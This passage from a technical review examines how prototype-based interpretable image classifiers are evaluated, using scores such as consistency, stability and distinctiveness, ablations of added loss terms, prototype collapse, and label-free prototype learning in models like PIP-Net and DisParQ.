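| Zhu and colleagues' model | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

The models' accuracies are within 2.7 points of one another, but their consistency ranges from 1.3% to 67.8%. In this set-up, only 13 of ProtoPNet's 1,000 prototypes reliably match the same part.

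Huang and colleagues had reported that both scores rise with accuracy. In this table, consistency roughly follows accuracy across models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The pattern does not hold for ProtoPNet across backbones, since its consistency was lowest with the backbone that made it most accurate. Its consistency stayed below 5% in all six combinations of backbone and number of prototypes.

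ProtoPNet's result needs some caution because Chen and colleagues designed it for convolutional backbones. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, its strongest matches on a transformer backbone are scattered over the background. The attention layers may have carried information about the bird to those positions, so a prototype could be responding to a bird feature even when its box is on a leaf. Background matches would also explain how ProtoPNet can score 64% on stability with almost no consistent prototypes, since boxes that contain no annotated part count as stable.

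The distinctiveness column measures redundancy among prototypes, which consistency misses. Five identical copies of a good head prototype would all be consistent, but four of them would add nothing. For each test image, Zhu and colleagues draw a box around the best match of every prototype of the correct class, then divide the overlap of each pair of boxes by the total area the pair covers. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average of these ratios. If a class has three prototypes and two share a box while the third is elsewhere, the ratios are 1, 0 and 0, and distinctiveness is about 0.67. ProtoPNet scored 12%, which means that its five matches for a species were mostly in nearly the same place. EvalProtoPNet with three prototypes per class had a consistency of 67.8% but a distinctiveness of only 25.7%.

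Distinctiveness can be calculated without annotations, and prototypes scattered over the background can score well on it. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a comprehensiveness score, which compares the total area covered by a class's prototypes with the outline of the bird. ProtoPNet scored very low on this too.

The highest consistency in their comparison, with any backbone, was 67.8%, so even in the best case about a third of the prototypes did not match one part reliably. The ranking also depends on the backbone. With a smaller version of the same transformer, TesNet reached 67.8% and EvalProtoPNet only 54.6%.

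### Synthetic birds with known class features

CUB-200-2011 marks each part with a single point, so evaluators have to guess how far the part extends. The annotations also don't identify the parts that distinguish a species. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, avoids both problems. The software that draws each bird records exactly which pixels belong to the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the parts that define each class are known.

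In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) used FunnyBirds to test three existing models and their own ProtoFM, which adds a small prototype layer to a frozen pretrained network. They adapted the consistency and stability scores to use the exact outlines of the parts. They also measured target sensitivity, which is high if an explanation assigns importance to the parts that distinguish the class. All scores except those in the last column range from 0 to 1.

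| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Target sensitivity | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 |

PIP-Net's prototypes were perfectly consistent, but its explanations completely failed to point to the distinguishing parts. Yet the network classified 99% of the birds correctly and had a perfect score for independence from the background, so its decisions must have depended on parts of the birds other than the ones in its explanations. A likely cause is the receptive field, since a feature vector at the position of the wing can contain information about the beak. A person who looked only at PIP-Net's prototypes would see the same part every time and have no reason to suspect a problem.

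ProtoViT shows nearly the opposite pattern, although its consistency of zero may partly come from how Turbé and colleagues adapted the score. They count a prototype as matching a part only if its strength there, multiplied by its importance for the class, exceeds 0.1. When 504 prototypes contribute to a prediction, many may stay below that limit everywhere, and they then count as inconsistent wherever they match. Turbé and colleagues also report that single ProtoViT prototypes often match different parts in different images, so the low score is not only an artefact. All four models scored at least 0.98 on stability, so this measure hardly separates them.

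### Withheld subclasses

Part annotations are rare outside a few datasets, but many datasets have classes within classes. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Pine and oak, for example, are both in the trees superclass. *Engram Memory Network* describes a test that uses this hierarchy. Each model was trained on only the superclass labels, and the test compared the subclass of a new image with the subclass of the prototypes shown for it. A model that explains a pine with another pine has learned a distinction that its training labels did not contain.

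The results are percentages of matching subclasses, with the standard deviation for the strongest prototype.

| Model | Strongest prototype | Three strongest prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.28 ± 0.91 | 1.95 |
| ProtoViT | 15.93 ± 6.55 | 14.03 |
| ProtoPFormer | 19.49 ± 1.60 | 19.42 |
| Engram network | 39.87 ± 0.72 | 36.07 |

The paper gives the chance level as 1%, the rate for a prototype picked at random from all 100 subclasses. ProtoPFormer's rate is almost twenty times that. But the models had learned the superclasses, so a better baseline is a model that recognises a tree and then shows any tree at random. Since each superclass has five subclasses of equal size, that model would match the subclass 20% of the time. If a share q of the displayed prototypes come from the right superclass and the model cannot tell subclasses apart within it, the expected rate is q/5, which is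 18% for q = 0.9.

On this reading, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT show no evidence of having learned anything beyond the superclass labels. They may still have learned some finer distinctions if many of their prototypes came from the wrong superclass, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened. Only the Engram network is clearly above 20%. Its prototypes reflect some differences between subclasses, though the strongest one still showed the wrong subclass about 60% of the time.

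These finer distinctions may come partly from pretraining, because the Engram network's encoder started with weights trained on ImageNet, whose labels separate many kinds of animal and object within a single CIFAR-100 superclass.

ProtoPNet's 2.28% is so low that it probably reflects a problem with the comparison. If the network had learned nothing finer than the superclasses, this rate would mean that only about 11% of the displayed prototypes came from the right superclass. That is implausible for a working network in which every prototype belongs to a class. In the same paper, ProtoPNet classifies only 22.4% of the CUB-200-2011 photographs correctly, while Chen and colleagues reported 72.7% to 75.7% on full photographs. The paper acknowledges that it followed each model's official protocol and did not reimplement all the models uniformly.

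### Distances that stand in for human judgement

Consistency and purity scores rise when matches fall on the same part, whether or not the two patches look alike. LPIPS and DISTS measure visual similarity more directly and need no annotations of the test images. LPIPS passes two images through a pretrained network and adds up the squared differences between their features at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. DISTS compares texture separately from structure, so two patches of grass can count as similar even if the blades are in different places. For both, a lower value means a closer resemblance.

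The Engram network had the lowest distances on all five datasets, but the size of its advantage varied. Its LPIPS distance to the strongest prototype was 44% lower than ProtoPFormer's on handwritten digits, 35% lower on photographs of skin lesions and only 5% lower on birds. The gain on skin lesions is weak evidence of an advantage, because ProtoPFormer seems to have failed on that dataset. ProtoPFormer's accuracy there was 66.95% with no variation between runs, and its prototypes carried no measurable information about the image, as expected of a network that gives every image the same answer.

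These distances can also improve without any change in what the network has learned about the classes, because a larger collection of prototypes contains closer lookalikes. When the Engram network stored 5,000 training images as prototypes instead of 200, its LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.575 to 0.534, while accuracy stayed at about 96.6%.

Prototypes can also resemble a test image in features that do not matter for the class. In one example from the bird dataset, all three displayed prototypes show a bird clinging upright to a tree trunk, like the bird in the test photograph. *Engram Memory Network* presents the shared pose as a sign of fine visual detail, but the network could have produced the same resemblance by matching the trunk. A sound prototype that shows the species in flight would also score worse.

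### ProtoScore and data without parts

Annotations of bird parts, such as beaks and wings, can't be used to score prototypes for heartbeat recordings. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed ProtoScore for such data in *From Confusion to Clarity*. It evaluates prototypes mainly through distances in latent space and applies to models that have an encoder and a decoder, like Li and colleagues' digit network. The software first clusters the encoded training examples of each class, then calculates nine measures between 0 and 1.

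- **Correctness:** the share of examples for which the model predicts the same class for the example and for its decoded prototype.
- **Consistency:** e^(−d), where d is the average distance between corresponding prototypes from repeated training runs.
- **Continuity:** e^(−d), where d is the average distance between an example's closest prototype before and after slight noise.
- **Contrastivity:** the average distance between prototypes.
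- **Covariate complexity:** how much closer prototypes are to their own cluster than to the next one.
- **Compactness:** e^(−0.08(M − 1)), which is 0.79 for four prototypes and 0.49 for ten.
- **Confidence:** e^(−d), where d is the average distance from an example to its closest prototype.
- **Input completeness:** the share of clusters with a prototype near their centre.
- **Cohesion of latent space:** how well separated the clusters are.

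The total is the unweighted average of the nine scores. "Consistency" here means agreement between training runs, whereas Huang and colleagues' consistency score measures agreement between images. Their stability score is closer to continuity than to consistency as defined here.

Monke and colleagues tested two prototype methods for time series, MAP and MSP, on ECG200, a dataset of normal and abnormal heartbeat recordings. The five MAP models had total scores of 0.65 to 0.68, and the five MSP models had total scores of 0.56 to 0.64. The highest total score on any dataset was 0.76. Lower validation error did not bring better explanations overall, since MAP's error fell from 1.45 to 0.26 across the five models while its total score barely changed.

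The average can hide a serious weakness. Three of the MSP models scored 1.00 for correctness but 0.00 for input completeness. They always predicted the same class for a decoded prototype as for the examples it stood for, but no prototype was close enough to the centre of a cluster to represent it. Monke and colleagues warn about this and recommend reading the measures separately.

Several of the measures also depend on the scale of the latent space. A confidence of 0.67 corresponds to an average distance of about 0.40. If a network halved all its distances and adjusted its classifier to match, its predictions would stay the same, but confidence would rise to 0.82 and contrastivity would fall by half.

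The larger limitation is that distances don't show what a prototype represents. A prototype for an abnormal heartbeat could represent the shape of the beat or a disturbance from the recording equipment, and the distances could be the same either way. Monke and colleagues intend ProtoScore for choosing candidates for studies with people, and don't claim that it can replace those studies.

### Features that nobody annotated

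A prototype can fail a test against annotations because the annotators left out the feature it represents. Turbé and colleagues found examples among ProtoFM's prototypes on CUB-200-2011. They looked at 50 random images for each of 77 prototypes and found that, on average, 86% of a prototype's images showed the same kind of thing. One prototype mostly matched people in the photographs, and another matched text such as photographers' signatures. CUB-200-2011 has no annotation for either, so scoring against bird parts would give both prototypes low scores or credit them with whichever part was nearby. Both prototypes are fairly coherent, but people and signatures are not sound evidence of a bird's species.

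Colour can cause the same error for a sound feature. A prototype for orange plumage might match the breast in one photograph and the crown in another. A person would recognise the shared colour at once and could use it to identify the bird, but the prototype would count as inconsistent because the parts differ. Conversely, a prototype that always matches the wing counts as fully consistent even if it responds to a white bar in one photograph and a dark edge in the next, or to the compression artefacts that Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately introduced.

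Errors in enlarged similarity maps also affect the consistency score, because the score centres its box on the map's peak. A sound head prototype may fail because the peak is in the wrong place. A large box can also let an unsound prototype pass. In the twig network, the bird's legs are directly above the twig in every photograph. Legs are an annotated part, so if the box around the twig is large enough to include them, the twig prototype counts as a perfectly consistent leg prototype.

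Even a perfect part score would not show whether prototypes are relevant to the classification. Suppose two species have the same head and differ only in their wings. Prototypes that match the head in every photograph would be consistent, pure and stable, but they would not help tell the species apart. Researchers can detect this failure with FunnyBirds because its makers decided which parts distinguish the classes. The part annotations for real bird photographs give only the parts' positions, so no score calculated from them alone can measure relevance.

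## What added loss terms change

The models in these comparisons differ in several ways at once, so their scores don't show which part of the training improved the prototypes. Researchers often add loss terms to constrain what class labels don't determine, and they usually test a term with an *ablation*, in which they retrain the model without the term, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. If a score gets worse, the term was contributing to it. If nothing changes, the term may be useless, or another term may have the same effect, so ablations are more informative when they also remove terms in combination.

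### Four properties and their formulas

Apart from ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs, most added terms favour one of four properties. None of them requires explanation labels.

- **Image content.** A decoder rebuilds the image x from its features, and the loss includes the error L_rec = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt image. To keep this error low, the features must contain more about the image than its class.
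- **Diversity.** Let P be a matrix whose columns are the prototypes of one class, each with length 1. The entries of PᵀP are the cosine similarities between all pairs. The penalty L_orth = ‖PᵀP − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, is zero only if the prototypes are all at right angles to one another. Other versions penalise overlap between similarity maps.
- **Balanced use.** Suppose a model gives each prototype a share of the responsibility for an image, and the shares add up to 1. Let c̄ᵢ be the average share of prototype i over a batch of images. The term L_bal = Σ c̄ᵢ log c̄ᵢ is lowest when the batch as a whole uses all prototypes equally.
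- **Few active prototypes per image.** The entropy of one image's shares, H(c) = −Σ cᵢ log cᵢ, is 0 if the image uses one prototype and log K if it uses K prototypes equally. The term L_few = |average H(c) − log K| keeps the average close to a chosen K. Another version penalises the sum of the prototypes' weights, which drives some weights to zero.

The last two terms complement each other. Suppose a model has 2,000 prototypes and K is 3. L_bal reaches its minimum, −7.60, if every image spreads its shares evenly over all the prototypes, which would explain nothing. L_few penalises this because the entropy would be 7.60 and the target is 1.10. But L_few alone would allow every image to use the same three prototypes. With both terms, training favours different small sets of prototypes for different images.

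### The Engram network without some of its terms

The Engram network, whose prototypes scored well on visual similarity, uses three of these terms: reconstruction, balanced use and few active prototypes. Its prototypes are 2,000 whole training images picked at random. An encoder turns each image into a memory vector, and each image also has a vector for its class label.

For a new image, every prototype starts with a share of 1/2,000. The network then refines a visual vector z in 24 steps. Leaving out an activation function that limits the values, each step is

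z ← 0.05h + 0.9z + 0.05Mc

where h contains the image's features, M the memory vectors and c the current shares. The step adds some of the image and some of the memories, in proportion to their shares. The network then recalculates the shares, giving more to memories that resemble z. A second vector collects the labels of the memories in the same way, but without any direct input from the image. The image can therefore affect the predicted class only through the shares. After the last step, a decoder rebuilds the image from z, a linear layer predicts the class from the label vector, and the display shows the three prototypes with the largest shares.

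*Engram Memory Network* justifies the design by arguing that, because these shares help both to rebuild the image and to classify it, the prototypes with the largest shares should contain relevant information about the image. The ablation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, tests this reasoning with two measures. LPIPS is the visual distance between the image and the displayed prototypes (lower is better), and the information score estimates how much the prototypes reveal about the image (higher is better).

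| Terms removed | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.69 | 0.540 | 0.121 |
| Reconstruction | 96.67 | 0.539 | 0.124 |
| Balanced use | 96.44 | 0.543 | 0.127 |
| Few active prototypes | 97.37 | 0.548 | 0.117 |
| Reconstruction and balanced use | 96.36 | 0.541 | 0.127 |
| Reconstruction and few active prototypes | 97.38 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| Balanced use and few active prototypes | 96.74 | 0.582 | 0.149 |
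| All three | 97.15 | 0.554 | 0.131 |

Removing the loss term that favors few active prototypes raised accuracy by 0.68 points and made the visual distance slightly worse. The gain is probably real, since two sets of runs with the full model differed by only 0.30 points. The paper calls this term a separation loss, although it is unrelated to ProtoPNet's separation cost. The ablation discussion gives the visual distance without this term as 0.582, but the table shows 0.548. The 0.582 figure is the value without either entropy term.

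Removing both entropy terms had the largest effect on visual distance, raising it by 0.042. ProtoPFormer's distance on this dataset was 0.623, so the two terms account for about half of the Engram network's advantage over it. Storing 5,000 training images instead of 200 changed the distance by about as much as removing the terms did. The information score, however, was highest without the two terms, so whether they improve the prototypes depends on the measure used. The paper bases its conclusion on visual distance.

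Removing reconstruction changed almost nothing, although the argument for the design depends on it. When the entropy terms were also absent, removing reconstruction even improved the visual distance, from 0.582 to 0.554. However, the encoder and decoder are also trained with the reconstruction error in an earlier stage, before the memory is added, and the paper doesn't say whether the ablation removed it there too. If not, the encoder may already have gained the benefit of reconstruction in that stage. The result agrees with the experiments of Bortolotti and colleagues, in which a reconstruction loss did not improve the learned concepts on the parity task.

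### Why the prototypes of a class become copies

Diversity terms are a response to *prototype collapse*, in which several prototypes of a class end up representing the same thing. ProtoPNet's loss does not directly penalise this. Two identical prototypes of a class add the same similarity to the class score, and the cluster cost depends only on the closest match.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That*, published in March 2026, argues that collapse is more than a lack of prevention. The argument starts from neural collapse, an effect that researchers have observed late in the training of ordinary classifiers. Even after a network classifies every training image correctly, the cross-entropy can fall further if images of the same class get more similar features and the classes move apart. In the limit, all feature vectors of class c equal their mean, μ_c. If this also happens to the vectors of individual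 patches, each of the class's K prototypes gets its best match by moving to the same point:

p₁, p₂, …, p_K → μ_c

The class then has K prototypes but only one pattern to compare with new images.

The limit is an idealisation. Neural collapse in ordinary classifiers involves one feature vector per image, while a prototype network has one for each patch and scores only the best match. If all patches of a bird photograph had the same features, the similarity map would be flat and a match would have no location. The argument is more convincing as an account of which way cross-entropy pulls the prototypes than as a description of a trained network.

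The paper also argues that soft penalties such as L_orth cannot reliably resist this pull, because training weighs them against the cross-entropy. A small example shows how. Suppose two prototypes of length 1 lie on either side of μ_c, with an angle θ between them. Each has a similarity to μ_c of cos(θ/2). If the classification loss falls by g for each unit of similarity, and a diversity penalty has weight λ, the total is

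L(θ) = −2g cos(θ/2) + λ cos²θ

When g equals λ, the loss is lowest with an angle of 72° between the prototypes. When g is at least 4λ, it is lowest at 0°, so the prototypes become identical despite the penalty. A hard constraint keeps the angle at 90° for any value of g.

But g changes during training. The pull of the cross-entropy on the correct class's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. At p = 0.98, the pull is only 0.02, so a penalty that is too weak at first may be strong enough later.

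Soft penalties can greatly reduce redundancy among prototypes, but the result depends on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues found that with five prototypes per class, two models with such penalties, TesNet and EvalProtoPNet, had far more distinct prototypes than ProtoPNet. They suggest that the penalties may explain the difference. With three prototypes per class, TesNet's distinctiveness was 41.2%, about half its score with five, and EvalProtoPNet's was 25.7%.

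### Prototypes at right angles

The model in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, called Adaptive Manifold Prototypes or AMP, replaces the soft penalty with a constraint. The prototypes of a class form a matrix U that must satisfy

UᵀU = I

so each prototype has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The set of all such matrices is a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold. Ordinary gradient descent would leave this surface, so after each step the optimiser applies a matrix decomposition that restores the right angles. Identical prototypes are then impossible, however strong the pull of the cross-entropy.

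The score for a class is

logit = Σ σₖ max (uₖ · f)²

where uₖ is a prototype, σₖ is its weight, and the maximum is over the feature vectors f of all patches. A penalty on the weights removes unneeded prototypes. AMP starts with ten per class, but most bird photographs activate three and most car photographs four.

The constraint does not ensure that the prototypes match different parts of the bird. If the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a patch with the feature vector (1, 1) matches both equally well. AMP therefore has two more loss terms. One concentrates each prototype's similarity map in a small area, and the other penalises overlap between the maps of prototypes from the same class.

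The ablation on birds used photographs cropped to the bounding boxes. For the deletion score, lower is better.

| Version of AMP | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 88.4 | 76.8 | 49.2 | 3.45 |
| Without right angles | 85.2 | 65.0 | 44.2 | 4.95 |
| Without adjustable weights | 87.9 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 3.55 |
| Without concentrated maps | 87.0 | 73.2 | 47.8 | 3.92 |
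| Without overlap penalty | 88.1 | 74.6 | 48.6 | 3.60 |

Removing the constraint had the largest effect in every column. On cars, it lowered consistency from 50.2% to 41.2%. This is good evidence that the constraint helps AMP, but the ablation didn't test a soft orthogonality penalty in its place, so it doesn't show that one would have failed. None of the four scores measures redundancy.

Carretero and colleagues tested more directly whether right angles keep matches apart. Their model, OPAL, gives each class five prototypes and fixes them before training. Each prototype is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so all 1,000 bird prototypes are at right angles to one another. Training uses cross-entropy alone and changes only the features that the network compares with the prototypes.

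OPAL also makes the prototypes compete for each patch. At every position, a softmax over all 1,000 prototypes turns their activations into shares that add up to 1. If one prototype has a share of 0.9, the others split the remaining 0.1. The network keeps each prototype's largest share over all positions, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and chooses the class whose five prototypes it matches best.

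Competition favors correct-class prototypes that match different patches. Suppose the largest share of each of the 995 other prototypes is 0.01. The cosine similarity to the correct class is 0.82 if the five correct prototypes divide one patch equally, with a share of 0.2 each, and 0.99 if each has its own patch and a share close to 1.

To measure collapse, Carretero and colleagues count the different positions at which a class's m prototypes have their best matches:

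collapse = 1 − (number of different positions − 1) / (m − 1)

If five prototypes match at only two positions, the score is 0.75. The table compares OPAL with a version that keeps the right angles but has no competition. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
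| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 77.3 | 1.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 78.7 | 1.4 | 85.5 | 90.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 1.0 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Stanford Dogs | 93.6 | 4.9 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72.1 | 0.1 | 94.0 | 96.1 |

When the only added loss term pushed prototypes toward right angles with each other, most of them matched at the same few positions. This collapse would not always be visible in the accuracy figures, because the collapsed version was slightly more accurate on pets and dogs.

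Removing the competition and replacing the maximum over positions with an average barely changes OPAL's accuracy on birds, but lowers consistency from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%. So a model that needs no added loss terms can still need other mechanisms to keep its prototypes distinct.

### Equal shares of the patches

Zhu and colleagues enforce balanced use of prototypes with a constraint instead of a loss term. Their prototypes are averages of patch features from a pretrained vision transformer. The method discards background patches, then assigns each remaining patch to exactly one of its class's prototypes. It maximises the total similarity between patches and prototypes while giving every prototype about the same number of patches. Without this constraint, one prototype could receive nearly all the patches.

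In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and train a small part added to the backbone. Besides cross-entropy, the loss includes a term that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of its class. The ablation gives these results in per cent.

| Version | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 66.4 | 83.0 | 96.7 | 91.0 |
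| No constraints on the assignment | 4.1 | 75.5 | 49.5 | 9.3 |
| Background patches included | 28.4 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| No second stage | 63.7 | 83.4 | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| Second stage without the added loss term | 55.6 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

The last row gives the clearest test of a loss term. Removing the term lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it lowered consistency by 10.8 and distinctiveness by 16.3. Consistency was also lower than before the second stage. Cross-entropy alone therefore made the network much more accurate but its prototypes less consistent, and the added term more than offset this decline.

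The other rows show why each column should be read separately. With no constraints on the assignment, the model classified only 9.3% of the photographs correctly and almost none of its prototypes were consistent, yet stability was 75.5%. When the prototypes included background, distinctiveness remained at 92.7%, because matches on different leaves are as far apart as matches on different parts of a bird. Of the three prototype scores, only consistency fell sharply in both cases. It isn't clear whether these two versions went through the second stage. If they didn't, their accuracy should be compared with the 78.0% of the version without that stage.

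### Whether prototypes should be real patches

Designs also differ in whether they use projection, which is meant to make the displayed picture an example of exactly what the network compares. Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, argue that projection lowers accuracy by moving the prototypes abruptly, and that the prototypes stay close to real features without it.

ProtoSolo scores each class by the single most similar of that class's ten prototypes, an extreme case of using few active prototypes. Imposing this rule on ProtoPNet lowered accuracy on birds from 79.2% to 72.4% but raised it on cars from 86.1% to 87.4%. ProtoSolo also compares entire 7 by 7 feature maps with its prototypes, instead of the features at one position. Its 89.5% accuracy on cars was higher than that of all nine models it was compared with, but its 74.9% on birds was lower than that of eight of them.

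Peng and colleagues then trained ProtoPNet and ProtoSolo without projection and measured the distance from each prototype to the most similar feature in the training images.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy with projection (%) | Accuracy without projection (%) | Distance without projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 79.2 | 79.8 | 1.36 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 86.1 | 89.9 | 1.16 |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 74.8 | 74.9 | 0.01 |
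| ProtoSolo, cars | 89.1 | 89.5 | 0.01 |

Projection makes little difference to ProtoSolo's accuracy or prototypes. The gain of 3.8 points for ProtoPNet on cars is less certain. The accuracies given for ProtoPNet with projection match those that Carretero and colleagues list, apparently from earlier publications. If Peng and colleagues also used published figures, other differences in training could explain part of the gain.

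ProtoPNet's distances weaken the claim that its prototypes remain tied to real patches. Peng and colleagues point to a cosine similarity of 0.93 on birds, but ProtoPNet calculates its scores from distance. With ε = 0.0001, a patch at a distance of 1.36 has a similarity of only 0.43, compared with 9.21 for a perfect match, so the patch shown as the prototype would hardly activate it. At ProtoSolo's distance of 0.01, the similarity is 8.52, which makes the patch shown a much better guide to the prototype.

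Peng and colleagues also checked how much of each prototype's box showed the bird. Without projection, 70% of ProtoSolo's boxes were more than half bird, and with it, 61% were. This suggests that skipping projection did not push the prototypes into the background, although all the photographs were cropped to the birds.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* defends projection because it ties abstract vectors to examples that people can check. AMP itself can't fully adopt projection, because replacing its prototypes with real patches would generally destroy the right angles between them. To explain a prediction, it instead displays the training patch with the strongest response to each prototype. Zhu and colleagues also display the closest patches, since their prototypes are averages over many patches and need not equal any one of them.

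The Engram network avoids the problem by using encoded training images as prototypes from the start. For the other designs, readers could judge how much to trust a displayed patch by its similarity to the prototype, which is easy to calculate without annotations.

### When the score resembles the loss term

Most of these ablations use one proxy measure to evaluate another, and sometimes the two are closely related. OPAL's competition makes it hard for two prototypes to have large shares at the same position, and the collapse score counts positions. A low score shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that people would see different features. The score would be zero even if five prototypes matched five neighbouring cells on a bird's head.

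Zhu and colleagues' added term also separates the prototypes of a class, and their distinctiveness score is higher when matches are far apart. The term's effect on consistency is stronger evidence because consistency depends on part annotations that were not used in training. However, even consistency scores are only comparable within one study. ProtoPNet's consistency on CUB-200-2011 is 1.3% in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, 28.3% in Carretero and colleagues' and 56.0% in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, partly because the backbones differ.

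A better diversity score can also come with less relevant prototypes. When Carretero and colleagues raised the number of prototypes per class from five to ten, some of the added prototypes matched background, and accuracy on birds fell from 85.6% to 84.5%. A species has a limited number of distinguishing features, and once these are all represented, prototypes that must differ from one another have to represent something else. Suppose the crested species, always photographed on a twig, has two prototypes. ProtoPNet's loss is the same whether they represent two crests, two twigs or one of each, but a diversity term favours one of each, so the twig is more likely to become part of the explanation.

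## Prototypes learned without the class label

A diversity term makes the prototypes of a class cover more features, but the class labels still largely determine which ones. Some designs instead learn their prototypes from another signal and use the labels mainly to decide how much each prototype counts towards each class. In the clip-art example, a network trained on class labels may merge the sun and the dog because both mean that the children are happy, whereas a loss that doesn't include the class gives no reward for merging them.

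### How PIP-Net learns from two views

PIP-Net introduced this approach to part-prototype networks. Nauta and colleagues train it in two phases. It learns prototypes without labels for 10 passes through the photographs, then also learns to classify over another 60.

In both phases, the software makes two differently altered views of each photograph. Nauta and colleagues chose alterations that produce views a person would still consider similar, so some human judgement enters the training. The backbone turns each view into a grid of positions, 26 by 26 for a ConvNeXt backbone. At every position, a softmax gives the 768 prototypes shares that add up to 1.

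The alignment loss compares the shares at the same position in the two views:

L_A = −average over positions of log(z′ · z″)

Here z′ and z″ are the lists of shares in the first and second view. Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching shares. A small example has two patches and three prototypes:

| | Shares, first view | Shares, second view | Dot product | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
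| Patch 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.43 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.98. Most of it comes from patch 2, which matches the second prototype in one view and the third in the other. If patch 2's shares in the second view changed to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, its dot product would rise to 0.52 and the loss would fall to 0.59. The loss is zero only if, for each patch, both views give the whole share to the same prototype. A patch with shares of 1/3 for every prototype in both views adds a term of 1.10, even though the views agree.

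A network could also reach zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A second loss term rules this out:

L_T = −average over prototypes of log(tanh(S) + ε)

A prototype's presence in a photograph is its largest share at any position, and S is the sum of its presences over a batch of photographs. The constant ε is very small. A prototype with S = 0.1 adds a term of 2.31, one with S = 3 adds 0.005, and one with S = 30 adds almost nothing. The loss therefore requires every prototype to appear somewhere in the batch, but not all equally often. Nauta and colleagues wanted to allow for things like sky, which appear in many photographs.

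The second phase adds a scoring layer with no negative weights. To compute a class's score s, the layer multiplies each prototype's presence by its weight for that class and adds the results. During training, the network replaces s with log(s² + 1) before the softmax, so the probability of a class is s² + 1 divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. For three classes with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an ordinary softmax would give the second class 98.3%, and lowering the other scores would reduce the loss only slightly. PIP-Net's version gives it 84.6%, so the loss still falls noticeably when irrelevant prototypes lose weight.

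More than 99% of the weights end at zero. On CUB-200-2011, the ConvNeXt version classifies 84.3% of photographs correctly and uses an average of four prototypes for the predicted class. If a photograph contains no known prototype, all scores stay near zero, and the network can abstain.

The labels set these weights and also change the backbone through the classification loss. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's strongest matches that show the same bird part, before and after the second phase. On test photographs, purity rose from 0.60 to 0.93 with ConvNeXt and from 0.29 to 0.65 with ResNet. Some of the rise may come from selection, since the final ConvNeXt model uses only about 495 of its 768 prototypes. But if the first score covered all 768, selection could explain the whole ConvNeXt rise only if every discarded prototype had a purity of zero, so the labels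 probably also improved the remaining prototypes.

Nauta and colleagues point out that even the label-free ConvNeXt prototypes were purer than those of four earlier models. But the earlier models used a ResNet backbone, and with ResNet the label-free prototypes were less pure than ProtoPNet's, which scored 0.46. The advantage before the second phase may therefore be due to ConvNeXt.

### How DisParQ finds parts

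Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, separate the two jobs more strictly. Their model uses DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, and keeps it frozen. DINOv2 produces features for the patches of a photograph and one vector that summarises the whole image. DisParQ refines the patch features to a grid of 32 by 32 positions and then works in four steps:

1. It compares each position with 1,024 prototypes by squared distance, and a softmax makes the prototypes compete for the position.
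2. It keeps the 16 prototypes with the largest average shares in the image and assigns each position to the closest of them. During training, a balancing step spreads this selection over more prototypes.
3. For each of the 16, it averages the features in the matching area and encodes their difference from the prototype as an attribute. The prototype might represent wheels, and the attribute the type of wheel.
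4. A decoder receives the map of areas, the prototypes' identities and the attributes, and predicts DINOv2's summary vector.

The main loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and the actual summary vector. Other terms favour smooth areas, varied use of the prototypes, and areas that rotate or shift with the image. Pardyl and colleagues use class labels only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the decoder's output.

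This classifier reached 83.2% on ImageNet and 89.4% on birds, against 83.4% and 90.4% for one trained directly on DINOv2's summary vector. The bottleneck therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but much of the information passes through the attributes. Each attribute takes up 96 bits, while the identity of its prototype takes up 10. On PartImageNet, whose photographs have outlines for 40 kinds of part, removing the attributes after the prototypes had been learned lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. A display that lists only the prototypes, such as a wheel, a door and a window, therefore omits details that the classifier uses.

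The link from prototypes to the class is also less direct than PIP-Net's sum. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one prototype from the description, run the decoder again and record how far the class score drops. The four largest drops make up 56% to 100% of the total. As in other transformer models, the evidence isn't confined to the outlined part, which Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge.

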